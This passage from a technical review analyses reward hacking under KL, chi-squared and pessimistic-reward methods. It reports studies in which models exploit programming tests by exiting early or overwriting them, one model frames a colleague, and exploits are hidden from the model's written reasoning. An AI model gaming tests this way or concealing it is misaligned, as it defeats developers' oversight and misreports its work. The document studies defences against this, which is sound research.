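The formula is slightly loose. Solving the original inequality numerically lowers the bound for Task A from 15% to 12%, which is still thousands of times the quantilizer's bound. As exploits become rarer, the quantilizer's bound falls in proportion to their density, while the KL budget's bound falls only logarithmically.

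The difference arises because a quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become, while KL divergence averages over outputs. A policy can therefore make a rare output far more likely with little KL divergence if it produces that output only some of the time. Kwa and colleagues show that raising a rare output's probability from e to a small value a adds about a × ln(a/e) nats of KL divergence. In Task A, making an exploit 1,000 times as likely, from one in 100,000 to one in 100, adds less than 0.07 nats.

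Training comes close to this worst case only if the exploit's reward is very large. With a reward of 100 in Task A, the best policy within 1 nat produces exploits about 12% of the time. With a reward of 1.5, the best policy within that budget produces about 35% good solutions and only 0.3% exploits, because good solutions are a better use of the budget.

The budget does protect well against outputs that the base model would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that a reward model overrated. The base model, Llama 2-chat, gave the best string they found a log-probability of about −1,340, so producing it even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats. By the bound above, a budget of 10 nats would keep its probability below 0.8%. Coherent exploits, such as a short command that ends a test early, are far more probable under the base model.

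### Training without a penalty and early stopping

Without a KL penalty, the objective alone would lead to full maximization, but training takes time to get there. In an idealized version, each step multiplies every output's probability by exp(η × r(x)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the total to 1. After t steps, the result is

π(x) = p(x) × exp(η × t × r(x))/Z

This distribution is the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/(ηt). Each step lowers β, so stopping early has the same effect as choosing a larger β. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that the reweighting also accumulates across rounds in training with a penalty, if the developer keeps replacing the reference distribution with the latest model.

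In Task A with η = 0.1 and an exploit worth 1.5, good solutions become more common than ordinary outputs at about step 46. They peak at 92% of outputs around step 81, when 5% are exploits, and exploits become as common as good solutions at step 138. A developer who stops training between steps 60 and 100 gets a useful model. If the exploit is worth 3, it becomes more common than good solutions at step 35, before they outnumber ordinary outputs, and no stopping point gives a good result.

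A KL penalty makes training settle at the divergence set by β instead of passing through it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early at the same divergence, and that they can yield more proxy reward at that divergence without more true reward. But early stopping requires someone to notice when to stop, and the proxy reward doesn't help with this because it keeps rising throughout training.

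Rad and colleagues have a more optimistic result for verifiers that make random mistakes, passing some wrong answers and failing some right ones. As long as the verifier is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, training drives the share of wrong answers towards zero, and the mistakes only slow this down. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards, they found the predicted boundary between learning and decline. The result doesn't cover exploits, because an exploit passes every time. Its pass rate is at least as high as a good solution's, so the rewards give training no reason to remove it.

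### An exploit has to be sampled first

The idealized formula updates every output at every step, but actual training updates the model using only sampled outputs, so it cannot directly reinforce an exploit that has not yet appeared. As a limiting case, training in Rad and colleagues' model cannot create a type of answer whose initial probability is zero.

Suppose a training run on Task A samples 256 outputs per step for 100 steps. If the probability of an exploit stays at its base value until the first one appears, 77% of such runs never sample an exploit. In the other 23%, training may amplify the exploit once it appears, so two runs with identical settings can end very differently. On Task B, practically every run samples an exploit.

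Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how an exploit's rarity affects the outcome. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one word. They ran a separate experiment for each word, with 128 outputs per step, and recorded how long it took for half of the outputs to contain it. The write-up mentions no KL penalty. The last column below shows how long each word would have taken if its odds had grown at the same constant rate as those of the two most common words in the table, as the idealized formula implies.

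| Word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% | Steps at a constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 28 |

The formula fits the two most common words well. The rarer ones took about twice as long as it implies, and "Tuesday" took more than three times as long, though it had reached 47.7% by step 100. At its starting frequency, "Tuesday" would appear in only about one batch in five, so training had little to reinforce at first. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that rarer ones only take longer to emerge. The experiment supports this down to a frequency of about one output in 600, but the exploits in Task B are rarer than that. All the frequencies in the table are multiples of 1 in 640, so the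 lowest may be based on a single occurrence.

An exploit can also become more likely before it is ever sampled, because training changes related outputs together. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the frequency of "iron" rose by 20 percentage points even though "iron" was not rewarded, apparently because the model had switched to a different story style.

The hidden word also took over faster when the visible reward was harder to earn. In another set of runs, the prompt listed explicit writing rules, the model earned reward for following them, and the hidden word was "silver". "Silver" took over after 38 steps when the model earned the visible reward only by satisfying every rule at once, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for each of seven rules and could steadily improve. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards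 compete for influence over each update. GRPO, as Rad and colleagues describe it, divides rewards by their spread within the group, which would strengthen this effect. If every output gets the same visible reward, even a small hidden bonus accounts for all of the spread.

Attempts to discourage the word "silver" backfired. Adding an instruction not to write about metals made its use rise sharply at step 41 instead of 64, possibly because the instruction mentioned metals. A rule against the letter "v", which also ruled out "silver", made the exploit more prominent by making the visible reward harder to earn.

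### Exploits in training with and without KL penalties

KL penalties help against some flawed rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty performed much better than those trained without one. In programming tasks with exploitable tests, the penalties researchers have tried have been less effective.

In the best-known study of such tasks, by Anthropic in 2025, models learned to exploit the company's own training environments and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. They used difficult programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. For example, a program could exit with a success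 code before the tests finished. The prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them.

Golechha and colleagues trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each model learned to exploit the tests for most of these values. They also trained one of the models over a wider range of values, up to β = 0.1, and lower values led to faster exploitation.

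The exponential formula may explain why such penalties did not prevent it. An exploit that passed the tests scored 4 points more than an honest failure. In the ideal optimum, an exploit with a base probability of one in 100,000 is more likely than the failing programs unless β is above 4/ln(100,000), or about 0.35. At β = 0.02, only exploits with a base probability below about 10^−87 would stay rare. The comparison is rough, since methods of this type rescale rewards within each group and apply the penalty token by token, but 0.02 is far below 0.35.

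The ratio of exploits to honest passes was also unfavorable. Golechha and colleagues had removed the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one attempt, so honest passes were probably rare, and the prompt made exploits easy to find. An exploit and an honest pass earned the same test reward, so no value of β would have changed their relative odds.

In other runs, the researchers left the hints out of the prompt and first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits. Before reinforcement learning, these models exploited the tests very rarely, while the original models never did. With β = 0, both Olmo models then learned to exploit the tests, but neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did. When the prompt also contained the hints, all four learned to do so. This is consistent with a model needing to sample an exploit before it can learn to use it, since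 the hints and documents change how often exploits appear.

The effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one evaluation, but its misalignment rate was below 6% in each of the other five. The harm from an exploit can therefore extend beyond the task where the model learned it, so a developer needs a higher ratio.

A penalty can also affect which exploit the model learns. In two runs with the smaller Olmo model, exploitation was about equally common at β = 0 and β = 0.02, but with the penalty the model's written reasoning more often gave no sign of it. The model would work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submit an exploit. Golechha and colleagues do not treat this as established, because they compared few runs. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a possible reason, from a different setting in which a model earns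 reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. A token-by-token penalty adds up over every token that changes, so changing only the final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing the reasoning that leads to it.

How readily reinforcement learning produces reward hacking also depends on the model and the set of exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b reliably learned to exploit a large collection of programming environments, but this behaviour carried over only partly to other tasks. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that it was harder than expected to produce exploits by reinforcement learning, using about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used do not transfer exploitation from one problem to another. Yet *Mitigating Reward Hacking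 with RL Training Interventions* did induce exploitation in Qwen3-4B, in an environment where the model could overwrite the tests. An exploit that works on every problem gives training many chances to reinforce it, while each of 26 types may occur too rarely to be reinforced.

### Staying close to an imitator of a trusted agent

All the guarantees so far are relative to the base distribution. Cohen and colleagues argue that even if this distribution comes from a model trained to imitate trustworthy people, staying close to it does not rule out things those people would never do.

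Their first point is that the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose a person never deletes a certain log file, but the imitator gives this action a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the person's distribution to the imitator's is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so training on the person's behaviour hardly penalizes the error. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does. The exploit density is zero for the person but positive for the imitator, and reinforcement learning can amplify any positive probability.

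More training data alone would not eliminate the error. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. Each extra bit needed to describe the variant halves its weight, and the number of extra bits depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward function are. With 20 extra bits, the imitator gives reward-seeking behaviour a weight of about one in a million once the event happens.

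In this example, switching to such behaviour therefore adds at most about 14 nats to the policy's KL divergence in total, however long the behaviour continues. If the highest rewards come from tampering with the reward, a KL limit of that size does not prevent it. More training data helps only because simple events run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that served as both the imitator and the starting point for training. The model played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. They designed the system so that its KL divergence from the imitator over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

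With a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

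A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if its base probability is one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 human conversations. If so, the trained model was further from human behaviour than from the imitator. Divergence per token can also mislead, because a longer conversation lowers the average without making the silence any less frequent. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track total divergence instead.

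The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can have a small KL divergence from an imitator. It does not test whether the most rewarding strategies are simple in general, and Mixtral only approximates a Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues also argue for limiting KL divergence rather than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest expected proxy reward become more likely, even if the base distribution perfectly copies the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

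### An imitator that asks for help

They propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the imitator. The new imitator considers every hypothesis about the person that is plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. Suppose there are two possible actions and three plausible hypotheses, which give the first action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, and the second 70%, 80% and 100%. The imitator gives the first action 0% and the second 70%. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks a person what to do.

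If the plausible set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any exploit that the person would never choose, so any finite limit rules that exploit out. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

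The true description stays in the set with high probability if the developer sets the plausibility threshold low enough. But a lower threshold admits more hypotheses, which lowers the probabilities of useful actions and leads to more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but they may never stop.

Nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. If every model wrongly assigns a non-negligible probability to a person using the same exploit, taking the lowest of those probabilities does not remove it.

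## Chi-squared penalties and pessimistic rewards

A KL penalty protects weakly against rare exploits because it rises only with the logarithm of an output's amplification. A developer with the same flawed proxy can do better by using a penalty that rises faster, or by lowering the scores of outputs on which the proxy is unreliable so that fewer exploits score highly.

### Average amplification and the chance of an exploit

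Let C be the average amplification under the optimized distribution π, with p again the base distribution:

C = Σ π(x) × π(x)/p(x)

C is the coverage from the best-of-n regret bounds, computed for the policy in use instead of an ideal one. The chi-squared divergence is χ²(π‖p) = C − 1, which is zero if optimization changes nothing. Making an exploit in Task A 1,000 times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.01, adds less than 0.07 nats to the KL divergence but 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to C.

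A limit on C therefore limits the probability of an exploit. To prove this, write that probability as a sum over all exploits and split each term into two factors:

P(exploit) = Σ π(x) = Σ (π(x)/√p(x)) × √p(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of Σ π(x)²/p(x) times the square root of Σ p(x), with both sums over exploits only. The first sum is at most C, because C adds up the same terms over all outputs and none of them is negative. The second sum is the exploit density e. Therefore

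P(exploit) ≤ √(C × e)

In Task A, where one output in 100,000 is an exploit, a C of 100 gives a bound of 3%. Capping every output's amplification at 100, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does, lowers the bound to 0.1%. The table also gives the guarantee for a KL limit of ln 100 (4.6 nats), a limit that every policy with a C of 100 also satisfies.

| Exploit density, e | Every amplification at most 100 | Average amplification at most 100 | KL divergence at most 4.6 nats |
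|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Task B) | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 (Task A) | 0.1% | 3% | 46% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

When exploits become 100 times rarer, the bound from the hard cap falls 100-fold and the chi-squared bound falls tenfold.

By the same proof, the probability of a good solution cannot exceed √(C × g). To guarantee at most 1% exploits in Task A, a developer has to keep C at 10, which limits good solutions to at most 32% of outputs. A hard cap of 1,000 gives the same guarantee without limiting good solutions. C must be at least 1/g for every output to be a good solution, and at that value the exploit bound is 1/√ρ, or 3% in Task A and 32% in Task B.

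Limiting C controls errors of every size, not just exploits. If the proxy's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is ε², the same inequality shows that its average error after optimization is at most √(C × ε²). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make this the main argument for chi-squared penalties in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the base distribution carries over to the optimized policy, which KL divergence does not.

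### Linear instead of exponential amplification

With half the chi-squared divergence as the penalty, training aims to maximize

E_π[r(x)] − (β/2) × χ²(π‖p)

Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives r(x) − β × π(x)/p(x) − τ = 0, where τ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since probabilities can't be negative, the optimum is

π(x) = p(x) × max(0, (r(x) − τ)/β)

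Under the chi-squared penalty, outputs that score below τ get zero probability. Above τ, amplification rises linearly with reward, whereas the KL optimum multiplies p(x) by an exponential of the reward. For rewards between 0 and R, the chi-squared amplification is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 11, while the KL optimum can amplify an output by a factor of up to about 22,000.

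The difference matters most when exploits score much higher than good solutions. The next table shows the largest share of good solutions that any value of β can produce. As in the earlier KL example, ordinary outputs have a reward of 0 and good solutions have a reward of 1.

| Exploit's reward | Task A, KL | Task A, chi-squared | Task B, KL | Task B, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80% | 90% |
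| 1.5 | 92% | 99.9% | 35% | 87% |
| 2 | 61% | 99.8% | 14% | 83% |
| 3 | 20% | 99.7% | 5% | 77% |

At the best chi-squared setting, the odds of getting an exploit rather than a good solution equal the exploit's reward divided by ρ. Exploits in Task A would need a reward of 1,000 to be as likely as good solutions. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the high-scoring outputs still does slightly better than the chi-squared penalty in every row.

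The best β here equals the average proxy reward of the base distribution, which a developer can estimate by sampling and which is about 0.01 in Task A. Setting β too high yields fewer good solutions. At β = 0.1, only 11% of outputs are good and nearly all the rest are ordinary. There is more room for error in setting β too low. With an exploit worth 3, exploits outnumber good solutions only once β falls below about 0.00004.

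Huang, Zhan and colleagues also built the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of its amplification. Their version, χPO, adds the amplification itself to that logarithm, which amounts to using chi-squared and KL penalties together. The number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the base distribution covers the policy χPO is measured against, not every policy the model could learn. They give an example in which every β for DPO leads to either overoptimization or excessive caution, while some β works well for χPO. However, the best β depends on coverage and on true value, and they know of no way to choose it from the data.

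### Sampling from the chi-squared optimum

A developer can get the same distribution without training by using InferenceTimePessimism, a three-step alternative to best-of-n that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025.

1. Draw n outputs from the base distribution and score them.
2. Find the τ at which the average of max(0, (r(x) − τ)/β) over the batch is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Go through a second batch of n outputs one at a time. Accept each with probability proportional to max(0, r(x) − τ), scaled so that an output with the highest possible reward is always accepted, and return the first one accepted. If none is, return one more draw from the base distribution.

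Suppose a first batch contains seven outputs that score 0 and three that score 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.1. The average in the second step equals 1 when τ is 0.43. The third step then accepts every output that scores 1, 65% of those that score 0.8, 12% of those that score 0.5, and none that score 0. If the batch is representative, the method returns outputs with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 in 57%, 37% and 7% of cases. Best-of-10 on the same batch would always return the output that scores 1.

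In best-of-n, the same number determines both how long the system searches and how hard it optimizes. Here β alone sets the limit on amplification, and extra samples only bring the result closer to the intended distribution. Once n is above roughly R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

where C is now the coverage of the ideal policy. The number of samples does not appear. Performance can still decline as n grows if it started out better than this bound, but it cannot fall below the level the bound sets. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third is the cost of too little. They balance at β = ε/√C, where the whole expression is proportional to √(C × ε²), the best that any method can guarantee. To choose that β, a developer has to know both the proxy's error and the coverage, and usually knows neither.

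Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the math problems and reward models described earlier, using up to 8,192 samples and the best β for each case. The table shows changes in accuracy compared with a single sample for the smallest reward model, OASST, and the largest, Armo-RM.

| Model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimistic | Armo-RM, best-of-n | Armo-RM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
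| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +1% | +13% | +12% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | 0% | +6% | +5% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +5% | +30% | +30% |
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +4% | +64% | +53% |

The pessimistic method avoided the losses with the weak proxy and sometimes produced a small gain, but with the strong proxy it gave up some correct answers, most clearly for Mistral-7B. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, Armo-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. On a problem like this, best-of-n is safe at large n, and pessimism can only make the results worse.

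Many of the differences on the other benchmarks were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger advantage where quality varies more finely, as with the correctness of whole proofs, but they did not test this.

### Penalizing unusual states instead of unusual actions

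*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, derives a chi-squared penalty from the definition of reward hacking given earlier. Let κ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The definition requires κ to be positive, which excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

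In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. A policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation measured on their behaviour provides no evidence about this case.

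Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits,

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/κ) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − κ²) × χ²)]

The gains are improvements over the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. If the right side is positive, the policy has improved on the base policy in true reward. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy makes the right side positive. It suggests a penalty of σ_proxy × √(1 − κ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a developer has to know the correlation.

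In the three-class model, the correlation κ and the good-to-exploit ratio ρ nearly determine each other. If the proxy gives 1 to good solutions and exploits and 0 to everything else, and only good solutions have a true value of 1, then κ² is approximately ρ/(1 + ρ), so κ is 0.9995 in Task A and 0.953 in Task B. A correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with one exploit for every ten good solutions. For a random draw from the high-scoring outputs, the theorem guarantees that at least 97% are good in Task A and 70% in Task B. The actual figures are 99.9% and 91%.

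The divergence in the theorem compares occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action within each state, so it can stay low even when small changes in action add up to a large effect. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy that counted the cost of insulin, one policy gave slightly less insulin each time. It stayed close to the base policy by the usual measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

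Nobody can compute the occupancy divergence directly for a complex task, so the experiments used a second network to estimate it. This network was trained to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's, and its output was used to estimate the amplification of each pair. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

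| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. Most of the improvement over the standard penalty came from applying the penalty to states rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. A KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9 on glucose control, close to the chi-squared result, and a KL penalty on states alone gave the best pandemic result, −10.24. Chi-squared was clearly better only in the tomato-watering grid. Agents that take many steps have more to gain from a penalty on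 states than a language model that answers a single prompt, for which states and actions amount to the same thing. In the language model test, the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

Choosing the best penalty strength required measuring true reward, which a developer often cannot do. Performance depended less on penalty strength with chi-squared and occupancy penalties than with penalties on actions.

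### Lowering the score of unfamiliar outputs

All of these penalties limit the damage but leave the ratio unchanged. A developer can instead try to change the ratio by making the reward itself pessimistic, subtracting from each score an estimate of how unreliable it is. If this correction pushes 99% of the exploits in Task B below the threshold, along with 20% of the good solutions, g falls to 0.008 and e to 0.00001, so ρ rises from 10 to 800. The correction improves the ratio whenever it removes a larger share of exploits than of good solutions.

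*From Curiosity to Caution*, published in 2026 by Zhuohao Yu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Adam Block, does this for best-of-n. A reward model converts a response into a long list of internal numbers before it produces a score. Yu and colleagues trained a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers from the tenth layer, using up to 5,000 ordinary responses from the language model and no labels of any kind. The predictor does well on responses that resemble its training data and badly on others. Its squared error d(x) therefore measures unfamiliarity, and the system selects the response with the highest

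r(x) − w × d(x)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers have long used the same kind of error in reverse, as a bonus that encourages agents to explore unfamiliar states.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B and the OASST reward model, training the predictor only on responses to GSM8K's grade-school problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

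| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. This partly reflects the weakness of this particular reward model, which made results worse on BIG-Bench Hard at large n.

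Some of the gain may come from favoring properly formatted responses rather than from detecting errors, since familiar responses tend to follow the format. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required format for the final answer. The familiarity check moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th place to first. The method might therefore do less against exploits that look like ordinary work. The flawed database programs described earlier looked like normal code, so a familiarity check would probably have missed them.

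Accuracy depends on what the predictor is trained to reproduce and how closely it does so. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 75%. Predictors that reproduced the activations more closely also did slightly worse, because they became better at reproducing the activations for unfamiliar responses too.

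The drawback is that an unusual but excellent answer loses points along with the exploits. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues as overly conservative, because it penalizes every departure from the base distribution, even where the reward model is accurate. In their own comparison on GSM8K, caution held up better at large n than chi-squared sampling, soft best-of-n or best-of-Poisson, and combining it with any of them was about as stable as caution alone.

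They also analyze a simplified model in which responses follow a bell-shaped distribution and the reward model adds a spurious feature to an otherwise correct score. If the spurious part varies as much as the true part, best-of-n achieves only 71% of the best available true reward, however large n is. With caution, the shortfall stays bounded while the best available reward keeps growing, so the percentage approaches 100%. Best-of-n never gets worse in this model, although it does in experiments. The model implies that to set w, a developer would have to know how heavily the reward model relies on spurious features, which in practice means checking some outputs against true value. On GSM8K, w did not need to be set precisely, since accuracy at 512 samples stayed between 80% and 81% when caution had 60% or more of the weight in the combined score.

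*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a related correction during reinforcement learning. It penalizes outputs whose internal features lie far from the base model's average, most heavily in directions where the base model's outputs vary little. The penalty is mathematically equivalent to a pessimistic reward, and the developer again has to tune its coefficient.

### Exploits that every reward model shares

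An older way to find untrustworthy scores is to train several reward models and see whether they agree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on the same data can differ so much on optimized outputs that raising one model's score does not raise another's. Combining several models' scores reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection. Ensembles whose members were pretrained from different random seeds did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

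Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of a set of bad outputs, and the system uses the lowest of the five scores. If the errors are independent, only one bad output in 100,000 remains an exploit. But if all five models overrate the same 5% of the outputs, perhaps because they learned the same bias from the same human comparisons, at least half of the original exploits survive. The ratio of good solutions to exploits then at most doubles, and adding a sixth model of the same kind does not help. A developer needs to know what share of the errors the members have in common, and cannot learn this from agreement among them.

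Taking the lowest score also rejects some good answers, because only one member has to underrate them. The other obstacle has been the expense of training several reward models, and Yu and colleagues point out that most organizations train only one for each domain. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less expensive successors, including ensembles whose members share most of one network and single models made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing more of the network saves computation but makes the members more likely to share mistakes.

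## How the ratio changes as higher scores are demanded

In Tasks A and B, every good solution cleared the same threshold, so the good-to-exploit ratio ρ was a single number. On most real tasks, outputs vary in quality, and a developer who lowers q or raises n is in effect demanding a higher score. Whether ρ then rises or falls depends on how quickly good solutions and exploits each become rarer as the score increases.

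### A ratio that collapses and one that recovers

Suppose the quality of honest outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. One output in 100,000 is a worthless exploit that scores 10. Honest outputs above the threshold count as good solutions. In the last column of the table, exploits are just as common but have lower scores, normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

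| Threshold | Honest outputs above it | ρ if exploits score 10 | ρ if exploits score around 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 135 | 270 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 140 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | 900 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 100,000 |

When every exploit scores 10, raising the threshold toward 10 removes only honest outputs, so the ratio of honest outputs to exploits keeps falling. Above 10 no exploits remain, but an honest output scores that high only once in about 10^23 draws. When exploits score around 3, the ratio falls and then rises, because honest scores are more spread out and raising an already high threshold removes a larger share of the remaining exploits than of the remaining honest outputs.

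When exploits score 10, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 1,000 outputs gets an average true value of 3.3. The average rises to 3.6 at 1 in 5,000 and falls to 2.2 at 1 in 50,000. At 1 in 100,000, only exploits remain. The exploit density is the same throughout, so a developer who measured ρ above a score of 3 would have little warning of what happens above 5.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) that a value exceeds x, for large x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every s > 0

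e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed, such as the normal distribution, is light-tailed. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common heavy-tailed example. About one in 940 draws from it exceeds 10.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the proxy's error. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, an output that scores 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have V = 5 and X = 5 as to have V = 0 and X = 10. If X instead follows a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. A high score is then evidence of a large error and almost no evidence about the true value.

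### Unlimited proxy reward with almost no divergence

This difference explains the result of Kwa and colleagues mentioned earlier. Whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies can earn unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

The proof constructs such a policy by picking a large score t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same among outputs above t and among the rest. The average proxy reward rises by about c or more, because outputs scoring above t now appear c/t of the time. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)). The table gives the exact divergence in nats for c = 1.

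| Tail of the proxy reward | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Power law, 1/t³ | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With an exponential tail, the borderline case, the KL divergence levels off as the required score rises. With a heavier tail, the divergence shrinks to zero, so c can increase too. Under the power law, producing outputs that score above a million once in 1,000 attempts raises the average proxy reward by about 1,500 with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats.

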